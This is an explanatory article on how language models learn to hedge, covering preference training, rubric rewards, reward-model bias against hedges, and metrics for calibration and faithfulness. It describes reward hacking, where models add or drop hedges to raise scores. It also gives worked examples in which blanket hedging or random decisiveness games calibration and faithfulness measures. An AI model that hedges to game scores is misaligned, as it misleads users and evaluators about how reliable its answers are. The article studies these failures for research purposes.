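# Verbal hedging as a gameable substitute for calibrated uncertainty in language models

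## Hedges, confidence and the scores that train a model

Hedging is the use of words such as "perhaps", "probably" or "I'm not sure" to weaken a claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hedge their answers, and readers take the hedge as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Whether readers should do so depends on how the model learned to hedge. Developers train these models on scores from people or programs that judge an answer by its wording and often cannot check its content. Training can therefore make a model hedge more, or less, simply because of how hedged answers score, without making the hedges a more reliable sign of its mistakes. Researchers call this kind of result reward hacking, because the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

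*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of reply to the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a strengthener, a phrase that expresses certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a hedge, or "weakener" in the paper's terms.

Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, so a grader who knows this should rank the hedged reply last, because the hedge only prompts a needless search. If all three replies instead named Nouadhibou, another Mauritanian city, the hedged one would be the least bad, because it is the only one likely to make the reader check. A grader who doesn't know the capital can't tell which ranking applies. Most will rank the replies anyway, and they tend to mark the hedge down.

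Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of replies to questions about obscure capitals and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on replies that expressed certainty. When the reply was hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. The sample was small and American, and the questions covered a single kind of trivia, but the result suggests that a model that drops its hedges will come across as sure of itself. In a follow-up game, the researchers attached expressions of certainty only to right answers and hedges only to wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, participants were relying on almost every answer that expressed certainty and almost no hedged ones, so people can make good use of hedges that reliably mark wrong answers.

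People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models communicate uncertainty, lists politeness, deference to a manager or teacher, the seriousness of the subject and the wish to avoid blame later. Models learn to write from text that people wrote, so there is no reason to expect their hedges to report only probability. A grader may also like or dislike a hedge because of how polite it sounds.

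### Confidence in numbers and inside the model

A model can also give its stated confidence, a number such as 70% for the chance that its answer is right. This looks more exact than a hedge, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that people round such figures, and that a listener takes 65% as an approximation while 52% sounds like a measurement.

Neither the words nor the number has to match the model's internal confidence, which researchers estimate in two main ways. The one that requires less computation uses the probabilities from which the model generates text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can combine these probabilities to measure how strongly the model favoured its answer. However, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that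 a correct answer has many possible wordings. "Nouakchott" and "the capital is Nouakchott" split the probability between them, so a naive calculation underestimates the model's confidence.

The other way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the replies agree in meaning. If nine replies out of ten name Nouakchott, the agreement is 0.9. This handles differences in wording better but takes ten runs instead of one. A long answer may contain a dozen claims of varying certainty, so *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits each response into assertions and compares each one with the full text of several other samples.

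A model can be internally confident and still be wrong. If it learned a mistake from its training text, it could name Nouadhibou ten times out of ten. An unhedged answer would then be faithful, meaning that it matched the model's internal confidence, but it would give the reader the wrong city.

### How likely is "possible"?

To compare a hedge with any of these numbers, we need to give the hedge a number, but words of uncertainty have no fixed one. For "possible", Ulmer and colleagues give a range of 17% to 89% with an average of 42%. They cite two studies that measured different things. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the average numerical meanings that students, physicians, science writers and others gave to 52 expressions across 20 studies. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*,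 studied which words speakers choose. They showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and asked them to describe, without numbers, the chance of drawing a red one.

According to van Tiel and colleagues, Mosteller and Youtz themselves took "possible" to cover 17% to 60%, most likely around 40%. The 89% presumably comes from the marble descriptions. That makes some sense, since a speaker can truthfully call an 89% chance possible even if few listeners would guess so high a figure from the word. So the exact endpoints shouldn't be relied on much, but even the narrower range spans 43 percentage points.

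"Possible" is an extreme case. Mosteller and Youtz found that the averages for most expressions moved only modestly from one group to another, and they singled out "possible" as a word with distinctly different meanings for different people. But a stable average can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes people as fairly consistent with themselves and inconsistent with each other: one person takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, another at least 75%. (Some of the studies it covers doubt even the self-consistency, because readings shift with context.)

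Official definitions of probability phrases don't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, which use a standard that assigns a probability range to each phrase ("very unlikely" is 5–20%). When readers saw only the words, their interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets beside the phrase raised this to 66%. Providing the ranges through a link or a pop-up helped much less.

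In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 language models rate 11 expressions of probability on a scale from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher values. The average for "possible" was about 51, against about 37 in the human benchmark. If a model's answers use "unlikely" with the same value the model gave the word in the test, a reader told that "side effects are unlikely" will infer a lower probability than that value. However, the test presented each expression in isolation, and models may use them differently in an answer.

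### From preferences to habits

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model given a question about the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers then train the model on questions paired with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply.

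Preferences come in next. For a given prompt, developers draw two or more answers from the model. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ in wording and sometimes in substance. A person, or another model standing in for one, chooses the better answer. Developers use a large collection of these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with an altered final layer that outputs a single number *r* for any prompt and answer. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B:

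P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that graders made. Suppose two answers name the same city, one plainly and one with a hedge, and graders pick the plain one 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the plain answer. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only through the graders' choices. It affects those choices when graders can check the answers. Otherwise, the scores reflect whatever the graders could see.

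In the last step, the model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes the reward model as at best a proxy for the real objective, which leaves the process prone to over-optimisation. If hedged or confident wording earns higher scores, it is an obvious candidate for over-optimisation, since the model can add or drop a hedge on any prompt without getting better at answering the question.

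Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can use it in place of a grader. The program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score then doesn't depend on a grader's taste, and hedging neither raises nor lowers it as long as the program can still find the answer in the text.

Most questions have no answer that a program can match, and for these developers increasingly use rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated a separate list of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of their method an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

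r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A reward for a checkable answer is the special case with one criterion, a match with the known solution. In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. During training, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each received a score.

An invented rubric for the Mauritania question shows how this formula can weight a hedge. The rubric gives "names Nouakchott" a weight of 1.0, which Gunjal and colleagues assign to essential criteria, and "expresses uncertainty" a weight of 0.3, which they assign to optional ones.

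| Answer | Reward for a match | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nouakchott, plain | 1 | 0.77 |
| Nouakchott, hedged | 1 | 1.00 |
| Nouadhibou, plain | 0 | 0.00 |
| Nouadhibou, hedged | 0 | 0.23 |

The hedge adds 0.23 to the score whether the answer names the right city or the wrong one, so a model trained on this rubric would score highest by hedging every time.

Scores can also affect what users read without further training. In best-of-N selection, a developer generates N candidate answers to one prompt, scores them and shows the user only the top one. When several candidates agree on substance, their scores differ because of wording, so even a slight bias in the scorer for or against hedges can determine which one the user reads.

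### One answer and many

All of these methods score an individual answer or a choice between individual answers. They are well suited to scoring hedges, because anyone can see whether an answer contains one, but poorly suited to scoring calibration. Ulmer and colleagues give the usual definition of calibration, which is that answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times out of 100 on average. A single wrong answer given with 45% confidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that the model is calibrated. Testing that claim requires collecting many answers, finding out which are right, and comparing the share of right ones with the confidence expressed.

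Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first hedges 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong, and states the other 70 plainly, of which 6 are wrong. Its hedges are informative, because its hedged answers are right 20% of the time and its plain ones 91% of the time. The second model hedges all 100 answers, a habit known as blanket hedging, so its hedges don't help a reader find the 30 errors. A grader who sees only one wrong answer beginning "I'm not sure, but" can't tell which of the two models wrote it, because the models differ in how they hedge across all 100 answers.

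Even the number assigned to a hedge word for a given model describes many answers taken together. Duan and colleagues started from a table of 115 expressions and the average probability people assign to each, such as 0 for "impossible", 0.50 for "toss-up" and 0.99 for "definite". They then fitted new values for each model by gathering its answers to mathematical, scientific and medical questions, recording which expressions appeared and which answers were correct, and looking for the values that best predicted correctness. Some expressions, such as "faint chance", appeared too rarely to give a stable value, so the researchers pulled the values of similar expressions towards one another.

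Models can still be trained for calibration one answer at a time. A score for a single answer can favour calibrated confidence on average if it depends on both the confidence expressed and whether the answer was right. A grader who cannot check the answer can react only to the confidence.

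## How to tell an informative hedge from a stylistic one

Once someone has checked a model's answers, we can test whether its hedges mean anything. The simplest test is to compare how often hedged and plain answers are right. Take three invented models that answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right:

- Model A hedges every answer, with a phrase that readers take to mean a 60% chance of being right.
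- Model B states 50 answers plainly, of which 45 are right, and hedges the other 50, of which 15 are right. Readers take its plain answers as 90% certain and its hedged ones as 30% certain.
- Model C uses the same wording as Model B and hedges just as often, but picks the answers to hedge at random. On average, 30 of its 50 plain answers are right, and so are 30 of its 50 hedged ones.

Model B's hedges are informative because its plain answers are right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 30%. Model C is right 60% of the time whether or not it hedges, so its hedges are purely stylistic. The two models hedge equally often, so the rate of hedging can't be used to tell whether the hedges are informative. In a real run, Model C's number of right plain answers would vary by chance, but it would usually fall between 25 and 35 out of 50, far below Model B's 45. Model A has no plain answers to compare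 with, so judging its hedges requires other measures.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and weight each gap by the size of the bin. In the form used by Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, it is:

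ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Model C's plain answers are 30 points less accurate than they sound and its hedged answers are 30 points more accurate, so its ECE is 0.30. Models A and B both have a perfect ECE of 0, although only Model B helps a reader find the errors.

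The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. If all of Model C's answers went into one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 60%, and the error would be zero.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the probability p_i given to each answer and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

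Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each of Model A's 60 right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to its total and each of its 40 wrong answers adds (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Model B scores 0.15 and Model C scores 0.33. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Developers can also use it as a training reward.

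Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out a standard way of splitting the score into three terms, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed in 1973:

Brier = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σ_k (n_k / n) · (p_k − o_k)²

RES = Σ_k (n_k / n) · (o_k − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

In these formulas, k runs over the confidence levels, n_k is the number of answers at level k, o_k is the share of those that are right, and ō is the share of all answers that are right. REL, or reliability, is a calibration error with squared gaps, so a low value is good despite the name. RES, or resolution, measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. UNC, or uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for all three models, which each get 60 answers right.

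| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers hedged | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Model B scores better than Model A only because it has higher resolution. Model C has no resolution and is also penalized for sounding sure or unsure at the wrong times, so a reader would do better to ignore its wording and assume 60% throughout. A model that never hedged, and whose plain answers readers took as 90% certain, would also score 0.33, so by this measure random hedging is no better than no hedging.

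The split also shows which problems can be fixed afterwards. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, reliability can always be corrected statistically, but resolution can't. If readers took Model B's hedge to mean 50% instead of 30%, reliability would worsen from 0 to 0.02 and the Brier score would rise to 0.17, but resolution would stay at 0.09. Telling readers what the hedge means would repair the damage. For Model C, the same repair would mean telling readers that its plain and hedged answers are both 60% likely to be right, which would only turn it into Model A.

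Resolution is easy to overestimate when a model uses many different phrases. If every answer had its own phrase, each o_k would be 0 or 1, and resolution would reach its maximum of 0.24 even if the model chose phrases at random. Siegert describes this problem for forecasts with nearly as many categories as cases. Grouping similar phrases helps, but he notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

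### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and chance would give 0.5. Model B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer is plain and the wrong one is hedged. Another 750 pairs have the same wording for both answers, so they are ties and count as half. Model B's score is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so it gets 0.5, as does Model C.

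AUROC uses only the order of the confidence levels, so Model B's score would stay at 0.81 whether readers took its hedge to mean 30% or 80%. This is convenient because people disagree about what hedges mean, but it also means that AUROC can't detect a hedge that is much too strong or too weak.

Answers such as "I don't know" need a separate scoring rule. Tao and colleagues exclude them when computing ECE and count them as zero confidence when computing AUROC. If they also count as incorrect, the AUROC rule rewards declining to answer. Suppose Model A declined 20 questions at random and hedged the other 80 as before, getting 48 right. Its AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.69 because each of the 48 right answers would rank above all 20 refusals, even though the model had shown no ability to tell which questions it would get wrong.

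Even without refusals, a high AUROC doesn't show that a model can spot its own mistakes. Suppose half of the 100 questions concern famous people and half concern obscure ones, and Model B hedges whenever the person is obscure. If it gets 90% of the famous ones right and 30% of the obscure ones, every figure in the table stays the same. But within each half, all of its answers have the same wording, so the AUROC there is 0.5. The hedge is still informative over the whole set, though a reader may already know that obscure subjects are risky. Computing the measures separately for each topic would show that the model hedges by topic.

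### Calibration without knowledge

Model A only has to estimate its overall accuracy correctly to be perfectly calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without even that estimate. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events, such as rainy and dry days, and the forecaster picks a method for announcing probabilities. If the method can include random choices, the forecaster can bring the announced probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever sequence Nature picks and without knowing anything about the weather.

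The random choices are essential because an opponent who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The calibration error would then be at least 50 points. A forecaster can avoid this by tracking how far off each probability has been. It then picks at random between two neighbouring values, one that has been too low and one that has been too high, with odds that make the errors cancel on average.

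The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except its random draws. They also show that the error of such methods generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T after T forecasts, so halving it takes at least four times as many forecasts.

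The theorem shows that calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, even when an opponent is trying to make the forecaster fail. It doesn't offer a practical way to game a chatbot's calibration, because a chatbot rarely gets feedback on whether its last answer was right. A developer who knows that a model is right 60% of the time on a steady mix of questions can game calibration much more easily by adding the same 60% hedge to every answer.

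Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day and one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, where lower is better. A third forecaster, who announces 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, separates the two perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

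Foster and Hart still consider calibration worth having, and prove that a forecaster can become calibrated without getting worse at telling which days are more likely to be rainy. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same number. For hedges, this would mean checking past answers that contained "probably" and using the share that were right as the probability for the next "probably".

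### Faithful to a mistake

The measures so far compare a model's wording with the truth, while faithfulness compares the wording with the model's internal confidence. These two standards can conflict. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of them. Calibration may require the model to express doubt about these falsehoods, which would misreport its internal confidence.

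The same conflict can occur across a whole test. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 in each of its 100 answers, states them all without hedging, and gets 60 right. If readers take unhedged answers as 90% certain, the model is perfectly faithful, but its Brier score is 0.33 and its AUROC is 0.5.

Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness to calibration because a model may not be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a model can be calibrated only by hedging every answer equally, as Model A does, which leaves little point in hedging. But it can in principle always access its internal confidence, which is what faithful hedges reflect. This is a good reason to train models for faithfulness, but faithful hedges help a reader find errors only if the model is internally less confident when it is wrong.

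### Measuring faithfulness

To score a response, Yona and colleagues split it into assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give the assertion A, judging only by how the response puts it. The other number, conf(A), is the model's internal confidence. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between them over the N assertions:

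F = 1 − (1/N) Σ_A |dec(A) − conf(A)|

A hedge on something the model is sure of lowers the score, and so does a plain statement of something it is unsure of.

The researchers estimate a model's internal confidence by resampling its answer 20 times and having a judge model count the answers that contradict the original. If 5 do, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Counting contradictions avoids mistaking a difference in detail for doubt. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are compatible answers to where Barack Obama was born. On 100 examples, the judge's confidence values had a correlation of 0.97 with values based on the researchers' own labels.

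This method suits short answers with one assertion each. For longer answers, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) checks each assertion against 20 full responses and counts a response that leaves the matter unclear as half a contradiction. If 8 responses support an assertion, 2 contradict it and 10 don't mention it, its confidence is 1 − (2 + 5)/20 = 0.65. A formula that counts only contradictions, such as the one in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), gives 0.90. A mild hedge on that assertion could therefore count as faithful under the first formula and excessive under the second.

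Liu and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating internal confidence, but left them out of their main experiments because the results matched decisiveness poorly. This reason is slightly circular, since the score is meant to test how well confidence matches decisiveness.

Average faithfulness can be fairly high even when the hedges carry no information. Suppose each of the three models has an internal confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions and 0.3 on the other 50. Model B hedges exactly the second group, and its faithfulness is 1. Model A is off by 0.3 on every answer and scores 0.7. Model C is off by 0.6 on half of its answers and by nothing on the rest, so it also scores 0.7. The average also depends heavily on how confident a model tends to be. If a model never hedges and the judge gives its plain statements a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness equals its average internal confidence,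 so a model with high confidence on nearly every question gets a high score without ever adjusting its wording.

Yona and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a second metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average across the bins, so that rare low-confidence answers count as much as common high-confidence ones. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

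A model can beat that baseline without using its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true of a coin toss between 0 and 1, but a level drawn evenly from the whole range would score about 0.67. A model that gives every answer a hedge the judge rates as 50% would score higher still. If its internal confidence is spread evenly over the bins, the average gap is 0.25 and cMFG is 0.75. The best model in their tests reached 0.70. So a score above 0.5 doesn't by itself show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Their plots of decisiveness against confidence would expose this blanket hedging, because a model that uses the same hedge for every answer produces a flat line.

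### From phrases to probabilities

The three-model example assumed that readers take a hedge to mean 30% or 60%. For real answers, many researchers ask a judge model for these numbers. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by adding hedges to 300 short answers and comparing the judge's ratings with the average ratings people had given the same phrases. The correlation was only 0.21 with the original set-up of Yona and colleagues, but rose to 0.67 with a different judge and new instructions. A judge that misreads hedges can make a faithful model look unfaithful, so this difference is a reason for caution about earlier faithfulness scores.

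Tao and colleagues object that the survey behind the original check covered only 18 phrases. They had four language models write 40,000 answers with varying degrees of doubt, then collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 of them. They trained a small language model to predict the ratings from the full sentence. Its root mean squared error was about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 with the instructions of Yona and colleagues. Some of that accuracy probably comes from how the researchers cleaned the data. They discarded about three quarters of the ratings, including any too far from the average for the intended level of confidence, which would have removed a lot of real disagreement between readers.

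A judge model's knowledge of the answer may also affect its ratings. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' prior beliefs strongly influenced the numbers they gave to hedges. A judge might therefore rate "it's probably Nouakchott", the correct answer, as more decisive than "it's probably Nouadhibou", although the hedge is the same. The decisiveness score would then partly measure correctness, and a model could appear to hedge its mistakes more heavily than it does.

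A single number also doesn't show how much readers disagree about a hedge. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent each hedge by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α / (α + β), is the average reading, and the concentration, α + β, is higher when readers agree more. If two phrases both have a mean of 60% but the first has a concentration of 20 and the second has 2, readings of the first have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and readings of the second about 28.

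This disagreement raises the Brier score, averaged over readers, by the variance of their readings. Model A would therefore score about 0.25 with the first phrase and 0.32 with the second, even though both look perfectly calibrated if we use only the mean. To build their list of hedges, Yeh and colleagues placed each phrase in statements that nobody can verify, which should limit how much a judge's own knowledge affects the rating. However, the judges were language models, which may agree more or less than people do. Yeh and colleagues also use "faithfulness" differently. Their metric measures how much a reader would have to revise the confidence they took from the wording after learning whether the answer was right, so it compares the wording with the truth rather than with the model's internal confidence.

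All of these methods rely on how a reader would interpret the phrase. Duan and colleagues instead fitted their values to how often answers containing the phrase were right. Liu and Cohan define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the average internal confidence of the sentences in which the model uses it. They also count the absence of a hedge as a marker. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was around 0.85, it would look unfaithful by human standards, but a reader who knew this habit could still infer the model's confidence from the word.

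The translation works only if different phrases stand for different levels of confidence and keep their values from one subject to another, and Liu and Cohan found that models often meet neither condition. Marker internal confidence is also an average, so it can hide a wide spread. If a model used "perhaps" equally often at 0.3 and at 0.9, the average would be 0.6, and a reader couldn't tell from the word which of the two applied.

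## How raters, reward models and AI judges score hedged answers

Graders who can't check an answer may score it by how they react to its hedging. Zhou and colleagues produced the first detailed evidence of this by examining human raters' choices, the scores of a reward model trained on such choices, and models' wording before and after preference training. They concluded that raters are biased against uncertain language and that this makes models overconfident. Later experiments strongly support the claim that reward models have this bias, but the evidence about human raters is still limited.

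### Human raters

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and strengtheners. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, raters must have rejected about 53% of the hedged texts, compared with the 50% expected if hedging were unrelated to their choices.

Strengtheners did almost as badly, appearing in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so raters rejected about 52% of the texts that contained them. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. That means they chose the plain text about 52% of the time if the 9% is a ratio, or about 55% if it is a difference in percentage points.

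Even this small effect may have little to do with wording, because the counts don't control for correctness and hedged answers tend to be worse. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), for example, models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. With those error rates, a rater who ignored wording, always picked a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise chose at random would prefer the unhedged answer 62% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and models tend to hedge on hard prompts. But a preference for correct answers could easily produce a gap as large as the one in the datasets.

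The datasets also cover more than factual questions. One contains feedback on summaries, and hedging what the original states plainly makes a summary worse. Another is synthetic, according to its title, so people may not have made all of the choices.

Separating the two explanations requires showing people the same answer with and without a hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), mainly a study of AI judges, did this on a small scale. Nine people marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. Three saw 100 answers in plain wording, three saw the same answers with strengtheners, and three saw them with hedges. Their verdicts matched the established labels 87.3% of the time in each of the first two groups and 87.0% in the hedged group.

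People who have the answer key and judge only correctness seem to ignore hedges. Preference raters usually have no key and pick the answer they like better, so they could still be biased against hedges, but the dataset counts don't establish that they are.

### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on the same four datasets, from the chatbot project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Across 183 pairs and 30 openings, plain statements scored an average of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

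The reward model scored plain statements 5.89 higher than hedges. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a grader prefers the plain version, but the raters in the datasets preferred it only 52–55% of the time. Either the reward model greatly exaggerated a slight preference in its training data, or the test was misleading. One weakness of the test is that the openings broke off before naming a city, so the model was scoring fragments that were neither right nor wrong and probably unlike anything in its training data. Another is that all the questions were of one type.

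In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test with complete answers. They used about 27,000 questions from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...", so the wording changed while correctness stayed fixed. They tested five reward models, the one from OpenAssistant and four newer ones at or near the top of a leading benchmark.

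The table gives the range of results across the four question sets. The last column shows the average drop in how often a reward model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer contained a hedge.

| Reward model | Preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | Preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
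| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 32.0–46.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 24.4–31.7% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9% | 46.7–62.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6% | 35.1–77.7% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0% | 26.5–66.8% | 27.1 |

On every set of questions, every model usually scored the plain version of a wrong answer above the hedged version, except the AllenAI model on general knowledge, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on the benchmark, but on mathematics it scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

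The figures imply that even without hedges, the OpenAssistant model ranked the right answer above the wrong one only about half the time. This is close to guessing, so the model had little accuracy to lose when hedges were added. Its smaller drop in the table therefore does not establish that newer reward models penalise hedges more.

Accepting hedges could be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the right answer. To see whether reward models do this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it didn't. On academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second, so its ability to recognise the answer made almost no difference. The AllenAI model was again the exception on general knowledge, at 84.6%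 and 23.5%. Reward models can evidently learn to accept hedges on questions they rank incorrectly, but most of those tested hadn't.

The researchers also removed most of the penalty. They recorded each reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and took the average difference between them. They then deleted the component of the activations along the direction of this difference before the model produced its score. The average loss of accuracy from a hedge fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on a separate general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The penalty is therefore largely separate from whatever the models use to identify good answers. After the change, the models still tended to score plain wording higher when they could identify the right answer, and on average scored hedged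 wording higher when they couldn't.

This is the best evidence that reward models penalise hedging itself, but it rests on a single phrase, which also makes the answer seven words longer. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models gave lower scores to long answers, so some of the penalty could be for length. Every question also had a known answer, so the results may not carry over to advice or open-ended discussion, where a hedge may be part of a good reply.

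### Before and after preference training

If reward models score hedged answers lower, language models trained on those scores should hedge less. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: one with only its initial training on text, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also gone through preference training. They also compared the initial and chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The models without preference training used more hedges than strengtheners, and the preference-trained models did the opposite.

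This is consistent with the reward scores, even though plain statements easily beat strengtheners in them, because most of the prompts included a request to express certainty or explain reasoning. A model that has to use either a strengthener or a hedge scores higher with the strengthener (0.82) than with the hedge (−1.86).

The comparison can't show that the scores caused the change. The LLaMA-2 chat models had gone through both fine-tuning and preference training, so either step could be responsible. The trained models may also have become more accurate, which would justify some of the extra confidence.

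*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift in stated confidence. Models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference training, the ratings were fairly spread out. Afterwards, they clustered at the top of the scale.

To see whether reward models could be the cause, the researchers took pairs of better and worse responses from a public benchmark and gave each response a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They had reward models compare each response with an identical copy that carried a different score. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for the worse responses. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, they also chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

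The two responses were identical, so differences in quality can't explain the preference. The result applies to numerical confidence ratings rather than verbal hedges. In the main experiment, the reward model received an instruction saying that the user had asked for a confidence rating. Without that instruction, the bias was weaker but didn't disappear.

### Two ways to correct the scores

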